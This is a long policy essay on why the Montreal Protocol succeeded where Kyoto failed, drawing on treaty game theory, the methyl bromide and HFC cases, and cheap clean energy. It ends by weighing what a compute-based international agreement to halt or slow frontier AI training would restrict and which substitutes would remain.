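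Suppose *b* is 1 and *c* is 3.5. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they would rather not cut. Four members would each get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop cutting and the leaver gets 0, so nobody leaves. A fifth country would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 4 by staying out, so it does not join.

Coalitions of more than four countries fall apart. In a coalition of 60, each member gets 56.5, but a member that leaves gets 59, because the other 59 still gain by cutting and so keep cutting. Others then have the same reason to leave, until only four remain. The other 96 countries benefit without cutting, and the total gain is 4 × 0.5 + 96 × 4 = 386. If all 100 countries cut, each would get 96.5 and the total would be 9,650, so the stable treaty achieves 4% of the possible gain.

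Cheaper cuts do not solve this problem on their own. If the cost falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the stable coalition shrinks from four members to two, because two are now enough to make cutting worthwhile. All countries cut only when the cost falls below 1, and then they need no treaty.

In an earlier version of the theory, Barrett concluded that a treaty can have many members only when cuts are cheap relative to their benefits. In that case, countries would have made most of the cuts anyway. He wrote in 1994 that the Montreal Protocol "may not have increased global net benefits substantially", as Swanson and Mason (2002) report in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*. He has since given the treaty's design much more credit.

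These models leave out much that matters between governments, such as reputation and repeated dealings. In *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of the statistical research on environmental treaties, Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022) note that more countries join treaties than the models predict and that members rarely break them. But they add that researchers struggle to measure how much a treaty demands, so a large membership may only reflect easy terms.

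### Trade penalties and the tipping point

Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, and that each outsider loses 0.05 for every member. A country that joins pays 3.5 for its cut and gets 1 back, a net cost of 2.5, but it escapes the trade penalty. With 20 other members, the penalty is 1 and the country stays out. With 50, the penalty is 2.5 and the country is indifferent. With 51, the penalty is 2.55 and the country gains 0.05 by joining.

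Each new member increases the penalty on those still outside, so once membership passes a tipping point of 50, every remaining country gains by joining. For a penalty of *p* per member, a country gains by joining when the number of other members exceeds (*c* − *b*)/*p*. A payment of *s* to each joining country lowers this threshold to (*c* − *b* − *s*)/*p*.

| Version of the example | Number of other members needed before joining pays |
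|---|---|
| Cut costs 3.5, penalty 0.05 per member | More than 50 |
| A cheaper substitute reduces the cost to 1.5 | More than 10 |
| Cost 3.5, but a joining country receives a payment of 1 | More than 30 |
| Cost 3.5, but the penalty is only 0.025 per member | More than 100, so never |
| Cut costs 10, penalty 0.05 per member | More than 180, so never |

The penalty does not guarantee that every country joins, because a coalition of four is still stable. Something else has to get membership past the tipping point. Montreal's negotiators dealt with part of this problem in Article 16, which brought the treaty into force only after at least 11 countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A country that ratified early therefore knew it would not be bound until countries with most of the market had joined.

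Once every country has joined, there are no outsiders left to punish. This fits Barrett's report that members never had to impose Montreal's trade restrictions because the threat was enough. But the restrictions would also have gone unused if countries had been willing to join without the threat. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have compared countries and looked at when they acted.

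### Did the treaty change what countries did?

The main evidence that the Montreal Protocol did not drive cuts in CFC emissions, at least at first, comes from Murdoch and Sandler (1997), *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*. They tested whether the cuts countries made in the late 1980s reflected cooperation or Nash behaviour, in which each country does what is best for itself, given what the others do. Under Nash behaviour, the theory implies that cuts rise with national income in nearly a straight line, after allowing for differences in what countries want. Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern. Political and civil freedoms also helped to explain the cuts, and latitude did so marginally. An earlier draft, Sandler and Murdoch (1994), *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

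Sunstein cites the 1997 study when he says that many countries acted on their own, but its data are in dispute. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the record, and that they overstated the cuts countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme. The way the gaps were filled also appeared to create a false link between income and cuts. When he repeated the analysis with the UN figures, he rejected the straight-line relationship between the two.

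Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that policymakers at the time were responding to the same data the two of them had used. They added that the UN figures might be distorted because large producers probably stockpiled CFCs before switching to substitutes. The point about stockpiles is reasonable. The first argument is weaker, because if the recorded cuts were partly an artefact, it matters little that officials believed in them. Under the treaty, rich countries were also to cut first, so a link between income and cuts would not by itself show that countries were acting independently.

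The prospect of a treaty may have led some countries to produce more CFCs. Montreal measured cuts from 1986 levels, so a country that produced more before the negotiations could end up with a more generous limit. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, modelled the United States and the rest of the world as two players and found that this raised world production before the treaty.

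Swanson and Mason tested the treaty's longer-term effect. They used data on about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988 to estimate how CFC production changed with income when governments managed the chemicals alone. Production rose with income until a country reached about $16,000 per person, in 1986 dollars, and then fell. Most of the world was far below that level. They projected from this pattern that production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty. The projection probably overstates the treaty's effect, because scientists reported the ozone hole only near the end of the period, and governments might have reacted more strongly afterward even without the treaty. Results from this method can also depend heavily on the form of the equation. An earlier study of carbon dioxide using a similar approach put the turning point at $35,000 with one form and at over $8 million with another.

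The two results are compatible if Murdoch and Sandler's applies to the rich countries' early cuts and Swanson and Mason's to the later phase-out, which included countries whose use was still growing. Developing countries had the most growth to give up, so they had the strongest reason to stay out.

The timing of ratification gives more direct evidence on tipping. Each ratification gives the remaining countries a reason to wait if they are mainly free riders, but a reason to hurry if there is a tipping point. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, modelled the treaty as a game in which governments decide in every period whether to join, while the net benefit of joining grows over time. He used ratification dates to estimate whether countries sped each other up or slowed each other down.

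Bellelli and colleagues report that countries' influence on one another shortened the average time to ratification by 12%, or 208 days, and that trade relationships accounted for a reduction of 11%. Without this influence, countries would therefore have taken nearly five years on average. The direction of the effect supports Barrett, but a gain of about seven months is modest and does not show that countries would have stayed out for good without the trade restrictions.

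Bellelli and colleagues also describe a 2002 study by the political scientist Eric Neumayer that covered six treaties and 175 countries. A country's level of trade helped explain whether it joined Montreal and two other treaties that restrict trade, but not whether it joined Kyoto or two others without such restrictions. If countries that trade a lot were just more cooperative, the link should have appeared for all six. Other studies in the survey found that countries are more likely to ratify a treaty that offers financial or technical help.

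Trade restrictions are better at deterring countries from staying out of a treaty than at deterring members from secretly breaking it. After 2012, emissions of CFC-11 rose unexpectedly, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were making it illegally. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against the producers. No member had imposed trade sanctions, so exposure prompted the government to act.

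### Why trade measures are harder for climate

Kyoto's negotiators could not simply have copied Article 4. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but not how much carbon dioxide a factory released when it made a piece of steel. Barrett notes that two identical products from the same country can have very different emissions, depending for example on where the electricity came from. Blocking climate leakage would require restrictions based on how producers make a product, a kind that Montreal's members gave up as impracticable.

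Governments have since tried this on a limited scale. In January 2026 the European Union began charging importers for the emissions released in making steel, cement and a few other goods. The charge protects European producers from competitors that pay no carbon price, but does little to make other countries join a treaty.

A tariff on all goods from non-members would avoid the measurement problem. Nordhaus proposed something similar. *Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy and social norms, describes his proposal as one in which members would give one another trade benefits that outsiders could not get. Barrett doubted in 2008 that strong trade restrictions would work for climate. They would have to be severe to change behaviour, and more severe threats are usually less credible because members lose trade too. Poorer countries that thought the treaty unfair might also see the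 punishment as illegitimate and retaliate.

In the example, a cut that costs 10 would need a penalty of 0.18 per member, instead of 0.05, to keep the tipping point at 50. Members would have to threaten outsiders with more than three times the harm, and the example does not include the members' own losses.

Barrett still saw a role for trade measures in climate agreements. He recommended separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with the best enforcement available. He thought a treaty modelled on Montreal could control industrial gases such as HFCs better than Kyoto did, and governments later took that approach to HFCs in the Kigali Amendment. In a January 2024 column listed on Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett* page, he and his co-writers again called for narrow, binding climate agreements modelled on Montreal and enforced by trade measures.

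### How the two explanations fit together

Barrett's and Sunstein's explanations partly overlap. Barrett lists conditions that made the ozone problem "unusually favourable", including modest costs, large health benefits and chemical companies that were well placed to make the replacements. He argues only that the treaty's design also made a huge difference, and that protecting the ozone layer looks easy mainly in hindsight. Sunstein accepts that enforcement was a more serious problem for Kyoto than for Montreal.

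The two accounts connect through the formula for the tipping point, (*c* − *b*)/*p*. Cheaper substitutes reduce *c* and a larger national gain from cutting increases *b*, so both lower the tipping point. Producer concentration raises *p*, because when a few countries make most of the world's CFCs and all of them are members, an outsider has almost nowhere else to buy and each restriction hurts it more. For AI, restrictions on advanced chips might have a similar effect.

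Substitutes also made the threat of trade restrictions more credible. Members that were replacing CFCs lost little by refusing to trade in them, and they gained by keeping non-members' cheap CFCs out of their markets. Producers, too, had reason to want enforcement. DuPont had insisted that a treaty bind its European rivals. Rabe (2026) notes that some firms with patents on the substitutes saw an advantage in Montreal's mix of trade restrictions and subsidies, because it spread those chemicals around the world faster.

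The order of events also suggests that each account explains a different part of the result. The threat of losing trade cannot explain why the first countries signed in 1987, since the treaty had no members yet to carry it out. American gains and the producers' interests explain that better, but they alone would not have brought in India or China. Both countries could make CFCs for their large home markets, so a trade ban hurt them less than it hurt a small importer, and the Multilateral Fund probably mattered more to them than the ban did.

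The absence of trade measures from Kyoto is only partly a separate cause of its failure. Governments choose a treaty's penalties, and those that expect to lose from the treaty have little reason to accept strong ones. Barrett himself warns that adding penalties may lead governments to weaken a treaty's targets to avoid being penalized. By Sunstein's figures, Kyoto would have left the United States $313 billion worse off, and its members could hardly have threatened the world's largest economy with a greater loss without hurting themselves. The Senate would probably still have refused to approve Kyoto if it had included Article 4.

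Step 6 of the argument therefore needs changing. Good prospects for substitutes, interested producers and an American gain explain why a core group agreed to limits and to enforce them. The trade restrictions and payments help explain why nearly every other country followed. Nobody can measure how much each factor contributed from only two treaties, because Montreal had all of these advantages and Kyoto had almost none. Step 7 is also too simple, because a new agreement that met all three conditions could still fail if its members had no way to make staying out costly. The restricted activity could then grow in the countries that never joined.

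## Other cases that test the argument

The ozone and climate treaties differed in more than substitutes, producers, the American gain and penalties. Legal Planet points out that the countries releasing most of the ozone-depleting chemicals lay at high latitudes, close to the thinning ozone, so they were mainly protecting themselves. The worst effects of warming, by contrast, will fall on poorer countries nearer the equator. With one success, one failure and at least five differences, comparing the two treaties cannot show which difference, or combination of differences, explains the outcomes.

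Cases where one condition changed and most others stayed the same help test the argument. Governments added the fumigant methyl bromide and HFC refrigerants to the Montreal Protocol after CFCs, so the chemicals and industries changed under the same treaty institutions. In energy, substitutes became much cheaper after 1997, while most other obstacles remained.

### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil before planting to kill worms, weeds and fungi. Its bromine destroys ozone about 40 times as efficiently as chlorine does. In 1992 the treaty's members agreed to freeze its use. The scientific case for going further was strong. The treaty's experts calculated that ending its use by 2001 would reduce the total excess of ozone-destroying chemicals in the stratosphere by 13%, more than any other step still available.

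The United States used about 25,500 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991, almost 40% of the world total, and roughly half of that went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. Only a few companies made the gas, among them Great Lakes Chemical and Ethyl in the United States, Rhône-Poulenc and Atochem in France, and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel. None of them planned to sell a replacement. France and Israel opposed any international limit.

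The treaty's technical panel on CFCs had excluded producers until 1990, but the methyl bromide committee included manufacturers from the start. They and many users pressed it to conclude that no alternatives existed. The committee's leaders said they met the kind of obstruction they had expected from the CFC producers but never got. In its first report, in 1994, the committee still found alternatives for more than 90% of use. A year later, most members thought industrial countries could halve their use by 2001, but some thought they could cut nearly all of it and others only a few percent.

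In 1997 governments agreed that industrial countries would stop using methyl bromide by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, with exemptions for critical uses. A CFC user could get an exemption only if the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. The test for methyl bromide was much looser. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, the country requesting the exemption had to determine that losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and that users had no feasible alternative.

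The committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for about 95% of uses. The United States still asked for large exemptions, relying on studies of growers' losses that the California Strawberry Commission had helped to fund. When other members resisted in 2003, the American delegate warned that a refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition" that supported such treaties at home. The other members then allowed the United States almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, the year methyl bromide use was supposed to end. *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, a US government page, gives the later amounts as shares of 1991 use.

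| Year | American exemption, as a share of 1991 use | Approximate tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 37% | 9,400 |
| 2006 | 32% | 8,200 |
| 2007 | 26% | 6,600 |
| 2008 | 21% | 5,400 |
| 2009 | 16.7% | 4,300 |

Other countries gave up their exemptions faster, so the American share of the world total rose from almost half in 2005 to more than 90% in 2009. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015) still authorised some use for 2016, eleven years after the deadline. For 2025, *Decision XXXVI/8* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed only 2.85 tonnes, for young strawberry plants in Canada, and Canada promised to request none for 2026. The methyl bromide chapter in the *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), from the treaty's technical panel, is mostly about quarantine. Exporters and importers still fumigate goods such as timber against pests,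 and the phase-out never covered that use.

The United States as a whole probably stood to gain from a prompt phase-out. The committee estimated in 1995 that ending use in stages by 2011 would cost at most $327 million, and later studies found that a phase-out was worthwhile for society overall. The treaty's trade restrictions and its fund for developing countries also applied. But the costs fell on a small group of growers who feared losing sales to competitors in China and Europe, and no large company stood to profit from a replacement. The trade restrictions could not help because a country with an exemption was not breaking the rules.

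The comparison with CFCs is imperfect. Substitutes cost growers more, producers had no replacement to sell, the exemption rule was looser, and public worry about ozone had faded by 2003. Any of these could have caused the delay. But the phase-out eventually succeeded in farming, so a lack of interested producers seems to have slowed it without preventing it.

### The Kigali Amendment

The Kyoto Protocol covered HFCs from the start because they warm the climate, but their use kept growing. By 2016 it was rising by 10–15% a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol had banned. That October, the Montreal Protocol's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to control HFCs too.

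Under the schedule in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), most rich countries had to cut production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by 10% from 2019 and 40% from 2024, and must reach 85% by 2036. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80% by 2045. Ten very hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia have until 2028 to freeze their use and until 2047 to cut it by 85%, because some replacements work poorly in extreme heat.

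The Secretariat expects these HFC cuts to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate of 0.03°C for Kyoto. The two figures come from different models, and the HFC figure assumes emissions would otherwise have almost tripled by 2050, but the difference is still large.

Several conditions that had helped with CFCs also held for HFCs. Replacements existed for many uses. Honeywell and Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business, held patents on the main replacement for HFC-134a in cars. The Alliance that had fought limits on CFCs, now under a slightly different name, led the industry's support for Kigali. The US Chamber of Commerce and the main associations of manufacturers, chemical companies and air-conditioning makers backed ratification. Members must also stop trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment from 2033, so American exporters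 would have lost some of their markets if the US had stayed out.

The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022. The amendment lets most developing countries start limiting HFCs five years after rich countries, and lets the hottest ones start nine years after. The Senate had rejected this kind of delay for a climate treaty in 1997. As with the original Montreal Protocol, senators accepted the delay when the cost was low and American companies had substitutes to sell.

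It is less clear how much the United States itself gained. In 2021 EPA put the net benefits of the American phase-down at about $270 billion through 2050, but that figure counts climate damage avoided worldwide. The American share would be much smaller, and the phase-down had no benefit equivalent to the prevention of skin cancers, which had made cuts in CFCs worthwhile for the United States alone.

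By October 2026, 175 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, and almost all had met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries they peaked in 2022, before any limit applied. The Ozone Secretariat calls this a significant achievement, but some of the fall since 2022 may come from companies using up stocks. *Kigali Amendment*, an industry summary, shows that most developing countries' limits depend on their average use in 2020–2022, which gave them a reason to buy heavily in those years. Auffhammer and colleagues found the same incentive for CFCs before 1987.

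Funding for developing countries is shrinking. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) cites an estimate by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that these countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. The total is 28% less than the budget for the previous three years. Governments also failed to agree on new measures against illegal trade. Air measurements still show higher emissions of the by-product HFC-23 than countries report, and governments responded by encouraging members to share data voluntarily.

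The United States has loosened some of its own rules. In May 2026 EPA postponed strict limits on the refrigerants in new supermarket systems until 2032. The limits cap a refrigerant's global warming potential, which is its warming effect relative to the same weight of carbon dioxide, at 150 or 300 depending on the system. Until 2032 the cap will be 1,400. The National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026) says food retailers had complained about high costs and a shortage of substitutes. EPA expects the changes to save $976 million in engineering costs, according to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026).

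Businesses that had prepared for the original deadlines objected. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*, reports a backlash from American manufacturers. HARDI (2026), an association of refrigerant distributors, went to court with two groups of contractors. Federal law still reduces the total supply of HFCs, so letting supermarkets use more of them leaves less for everyone else. According to the contractors, EPA's own analysis projects that this will raise refrigerant prices by 12–24% by 2029. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how EPA runs the phase-down (Kurt 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). The limit on supply has therefore survived under a president who has pulled the country out of the Paris Agreement, and some of its strongest defenders are companies it regulates, as Oye and Maxwell's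 account of stable regulation predicts.

Kigali shows that Montreal's methods can work for a greenhouse gas, and without a fear of cancer. At least for gases with good substitutes, this is evidence against Legal Planet's claim that targets and timetables will not work for climate. HFC use grew under Kyoto and fell under Kigali, but better substitutes arrived in between, so the comparison can't show whether the treaty's design mattered more than the substitutes.

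### Cheaper clean energy

Solar panels cost several dollars per watt of capacity in 1997 and now cost a small fraction of a dollar. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the average cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, to a little over 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the cost from new onshore wind farms fell by about 70%. The cost of large batteries for the electricity grid fell by more than 90%.

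If cheap substitutes were enough, emissions should have fallen and governments should have become more willing to accept binding commitments. But by 2024 global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were almost 75% higher than in 1990. Clean energy is now the usual choice for new electricity supply, but so far it has mostly met growing demand without replacing much existing fossil fuel use.

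An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose power from a new solar plant costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and power from a new coal plant costs 7 cents, of which 3 cents is fuel and other running costs. A company that needs more power saves 3 cents by building solar. A company that already owns a coal plant has already paid to build it, so it compares 4 cents with 3 and keeps burning coal. Solar power would have to become more than 25% cheaper for closing the plant to save money, and cheaper still if the company also had to buy batteries for the night. Much of the world's fossil fuel also goes to vehicles, steelworks and heating, where users first have to replace their equipment. The substitute is therefore cheap only for the first part of the cut.

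Cheaper energy has still probably helped. Projections of warming by 2100 have fallen from 4–7°C to about 2.7–3.2°C, partly because of new policies and partly because of cheaper technology. Governments caused some of the fall in prices without a treaty requiring them to act. Germany guaranteed solar producers high prices, and China supported its manufacturers.

Governments became no more willing to accept binding limits as solar power got cheaper. Most of the fall in solar prices came after 2010, and in the same decade several rich countries declined new Kyoto targets and the Paris Agreement made targets voluntary. The European Union is the main exception. One explanation is that coal and oil producers still have great influence and expect to lose from a binding agreement, while makers of solar panels can sell them without one. Another is that cheap substitutes make a treaty less necessary,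 because countries then cut emissions on their own, as in the two-country example. That explains why countries build solar plants without a treaty, but not why they keep old coal plants open.

### A leading power that paid

None of these environmental agreements clearly shows a leading power joining at a net loss. Britain's campaign against the slave trade comes closer. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then spent about sixty years pressing other countries to end theirs, through treaties that let British warships stop and search their ships. Among other payments, it gave Spain £400,000 and Portugal £300,000 in connection with early agreements, and it kept a naval squadron off West Africa.

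The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it an average of 1.8% of its national income a year and led to about 5,000 British deaths. They attribute the campaign to religious reformers whose votes mattered to both parties in Parliament. The estimate depends on assumptions about how the sugar trade would have developed without the campaign, and some historians argue that slavery was already losing its value to Britain. Self-interest also played a part, because British sugar planters could no longer import slaves and wanted the ban to bind their rivals in Cuba and Brazil, much as DuPont wanted a treaty that bound ICI.

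Britain's campaign against the slave trade suggests that a country can accept a real loss if enough of its voters or legislators care about the cause. But other countries often agreed to end the trade only under pressure. Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850, after British warships had seized slave ships in its harbours.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on the three conditions and on enforcement. The leading power is Britain in the last row and the United States in the others.

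| Case | Good prospect of a substitute | Leading producers expected to gain | Leading power expected a net gain | Penalties or payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes, a very large one | Yes | Almost complete phase-out |
| Methyl bromide, Montreal Protocol | For most uses, at a higher cost | No | Probably | Yes | Farm use ended, more than ten years late in the United States |
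| HFCs, Kigali Amendment | For many uses | Yes | Probably | Yes | 175 members; use fell in 2024 |
| Fossil fuels, Kyoto Protocol | No | No | No | Weak | United States stayed out; world emissions rose |
| Fossil fuels, Paris Agreement | For much new electricity | No | Disputed | Some payments, no penalties | Voluntary targets; record emissions |
| Slave trade, British treaties | No | Mostly not | No | Payments and naval force | Trade ended after about sixty years |

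A good prospect of a substitute comes closest to being a necessary condition. All three agreements that reduced a pollutant had that prospect for many uses, and Kyoto did not. The Paris Agreement suggests that a substitute is not enough, especially when it is cheap only for new equipment. Britain's campaign succeeded without a substitute, but it relied on the world's strongest navy.

Producers that expect to gain seem helpful but not necessary. The phase-out of methyl bromide had no such producers, and it was slow but succeeded in farming. The leading power probably gained overall in every environmental success, so a national gain may be necessary for treaties of this kind. It does not guarantee quick action, because a small group of losers can delay a phase-out that has a larger national benefit, as with methyl bromide.

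The effect of enforcement is the hardest to judge because all the cases under the Montreal Protocol had trade restrictions and payments, while the two climate agreements had neither strong penalties nor good substitutes for most uses. It is therefore unclear from these cases whether Kigali would have succeeded without the threat of lost trade, or whether Kyoto would have done better with that threat.

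All of these conclusions are weak. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and the six cases cover at most five. Three of the cases also share a treaty, a fund and many officials, so they are not independent tests. The results also depend on how each case is judged. Growers insisted that methyl bromide had no adequate substitute. If they were right, its phase-out in farming succeeded without one, and substitutes would no longer look necessary for success.

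## What an AI agreement would restrict, and what could take its place

In the agreements compared so far, a good prospect of a substitute came closest to being a necessary condition for success. Whether frontier AI has a substitute depends on what an agreement would ban. The main proposals would restrict training rather than ban AI as such. In training, computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model performs well. Most of the proposals would still let people run finished models, which is called inference. The Montreal Protocol took away a product that people were using, whereas a limit on training would mostly prevent new products from being made. Users would therefore notice the limit only when the new models they expected did not appear.

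### A halt, a conditional pause or a slower pace

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has written the full text of a treaty for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can say in advance which model would be the first to have that ability, so the proposal limits compute, the processing power used in training. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

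| Activity | Size | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Allowed with approval, inspectors and approved techniques only |
| Training | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than the power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

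Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴, so a small cluster outside the monitoring system could not quickly complete a banned run. The cap is slightly below the state of the art of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of that period, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, so governments could not recall them but could still stop further large training runs.

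The draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. It permits and encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate modelling and specialised robots. An international technical body could authorise training above the cap for medicine, self-driving vehicles or safety tests. The halt might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

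Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which development continues unless tests reveal an unacceptable risk. Above a compute threshold, government AI safety institutes would examine each model during training, with access to its inner workings. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a set level. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to pause that model's development. Under their proposal, the institutes would set the compute threshold. The thresholds in the other proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

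How much this treaty would restrict depends on the tests, which are weak. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Changing the wording of a question can change the result, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Researchers also disagree about who should prove what. Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that it is safe. With weak tests, a treaty might stop almost nothing if it required proof of danger, and almost everything above the threshold if it required proof of safety.

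A slower pace, which the heads of several AI companies called for in 2026, would let the ceiling rise on a schedule. The compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Five more years of that would multiply it by about 3,000, while a ceiling that doubled every year would multiply it by 32. Slowing is not much easier to organise than stopping. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that both need largely the same machinery, because governments have to know what the chips are doing in either case. (Barnett works at MIRI and is a different person from Scott Barrett, the treaty economist.)

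### Keeping existing models in use

Under any of these agreements, the most obvious substitute for a new model is the old one. For a company that uses AI to answer customers or check contracts, keeping the old model would cost nothing extra. The MIRI draft would also allow some improvement, because it permits further training of up to 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

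The best argument that an AI agreement would be cheap is that a halt on training would leave existing models on sale. Everything AI companies earn from customers today comes from those models, and the companies would also save the cost of the next training run. Users would not have to change anything, whereas the ban on CFCs required refrigerators to be redesigned.

The loss would come later, as users went without models they would otherwise have had. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, gives one estimate of its size in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The estimate uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of the length of task that models complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. On METR's 2026 figures, that length had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about sevenfold a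 year. Tadepalli combines this with data on how long AI research tasks take people, and estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the AI research work it could not do before. On those figures, a model one year behind the frontier leaves roughly twelve times as much of that work to humans as a frontier model does.

That estimate rests on 96 test tasks, on an assumption about how many very long tasks there are, and on treating a task as done if the model succeeds half the time. It also concerns AI research, while plenty of office work may need nothing better than the models of 2025. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that frozen models would keep most of the benefit for long. They would go on providing today's benefit, but this would be a shrinking share of what AI could otherwise have provided.

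Whether using old models removes the hazard depends on how old they are. Scher and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious that running the models of August 2025 could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Under Barnett's strict test, a system is catastrophically dangerous if it could do great harm itself, substantially help to build one that would, or be modified to do either. Tadepalli notes that AI companies now report that AI is speeding up their research. If that help is already substantial, the newest models are catastrophically dangerous by Barnett's test.

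An agreement would then have to control the running of models as well as their training, and running is much harder to control. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and no inspector can prove that every copy is gone. Unlike the limited stock of recycled halons that kept old fire systems working, copies of a model are not used up.

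Governments could respond by letting monitored chips run only approved, older models. The substitute would then require users to give up products they already had. Waiting therefore makes existing models both more useful and more dangerous to keep.

### Narrow systems for science and medicine

A narrow system does one kind of task. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot hold a conversation, earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. When a problem has a clear goal and plenty of data, a narrow system can give scientists much of what they want from AI. But it cannot read a new field's literature, plan a project or write the grant application, and each new problem needs its own data and design. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of AI's future value narrow systems could supply.

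Substitutes such as protein models remove most of the hazard that the MIRI draft is aimed at, since they have no general ability to plan. But a system that designs useful molecules might also design poisons, and the draft's compute limits would not cover such a system if it were small.

The boundary is also hard to draw. A narrow tool that only writes software can still speed up AI research, and a training method invented for medical scans might work on general models too. Some scientific models are large. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so it would have needed an exemption.

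Loose exemptions were the weak point of the methyl bromide phase-out. The MIRI draft is stricter, since an international official would have to approve each exemption and either the United States or China could veto it. But hospitals and drug companies would press the official for exemptions, as strawberry growers did for methyl bromide, and they would have a better case.

### Getting more from the models that remain

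People can also get more out of a model without replacing it. A firm can write better instructions, connect the model to its databases, give it tools or reorganise work around it. This costs no more than any other change in how a firm works, and the benefit could be large, since organisations often take years to make full use of a new technology. The MIRI draft excludes prompting (writing instructions for a model) from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models.

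Some ways of improving a model without new training bring back the hazard. For example, developers can let a model work on a problem for longer, which improves its answers. Barnett warns that this could make some models dangerously capable, although it might take so much compute that only large, monitored clusters could do it.

Tadepalli's work suggests that making models cheaper to run is not as harmless as it looks. He asks when AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people, because AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them. In his model, AI has to take over a growing range of research tasks for this to happen, since the tasks left to humans would otherwise hold up the rest. It also has to get more work out of each chip, since the same chips would otherwise be spread ever more thinly over those tasks.

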